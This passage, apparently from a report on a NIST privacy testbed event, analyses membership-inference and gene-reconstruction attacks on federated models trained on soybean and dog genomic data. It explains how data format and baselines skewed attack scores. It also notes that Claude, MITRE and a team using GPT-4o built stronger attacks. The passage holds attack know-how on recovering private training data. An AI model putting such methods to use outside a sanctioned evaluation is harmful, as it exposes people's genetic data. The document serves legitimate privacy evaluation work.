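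Choosing between these explanations would require the scores for each client at each budget, the false positives, and the number of challenge records per client. According to NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page, updated in October 2026, the training code and the soybean data are now public, and de Carvalho Bertoli has published the attack's code. An evaluator could use these to test the explanations with new experiments, drawing new members and non-members at random from each client's plants, training many models per budget, and including versions with clipping but no noise.

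### Reconstruction and better attackers

The event also tested reconstruction, in which the attacker tries to recover the genes of training records from a model update. Most genes have the same publicly known value in nearly every individual, so an attacker could score very highly by guessing the usual value everywhere. To address this imputation problem, NIST kept only genes that vary a lot between individuals, grouped those that tend to occur together, and took about 30 from the most variable and most independent groups. These genes were enough to single out more than 80% of the individuals.

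On the soybean data, attackers recovered less than 10% of these identifying genes, with some differences between ε = 5, ε = 200 and no noise. The data format greatly affected the measured accuracy. The models represented each gene as four columns, with a 1 in the column for its actual value and 0 in the other three. An attacker who answers 0 everywhere therefore gets three quarters of the columns right without getting any gene right. When NIST gave credit for correct zeros, the attackers' accuracy rose to nearly the share of zeros in the data.

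On the dog data, resistance to attack was again the same at ε = 20, ε = 200 and with no noise. NIST then gave the problem separately to MITRE and to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both made sure each gene received exactly one value and reduced the number of dimensions, and attack accuracy rose to as much as 40%. The models had not changed, so the earlier low scores had measured the attackers' handling of the data more than the models' privacy protection.

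However, the 40% should be compared with its own baseline, the success rate of guessing. If NIST scored one gene at a time, choosing randomly among four values would be right 25% of the time, and for a gene with two common values, guessing the more frequent one would be right at least about half the time. Scores below 10% would then be worse than guessing, and part of the improvement would come from giving valid answers. Success on a third task, telling whether an update included data from a hound, stayed at about 50% throughout.

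During the event, an outside team called "m00c0w" got help from the standard version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2024, by giving it the problem statement and NIST's background material on attacks and software libraries. NIST describes the resulting attack as highly successful. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so an attacker with little expertise could now try many more approaches against the same soybean models than the 2025 entrants did.
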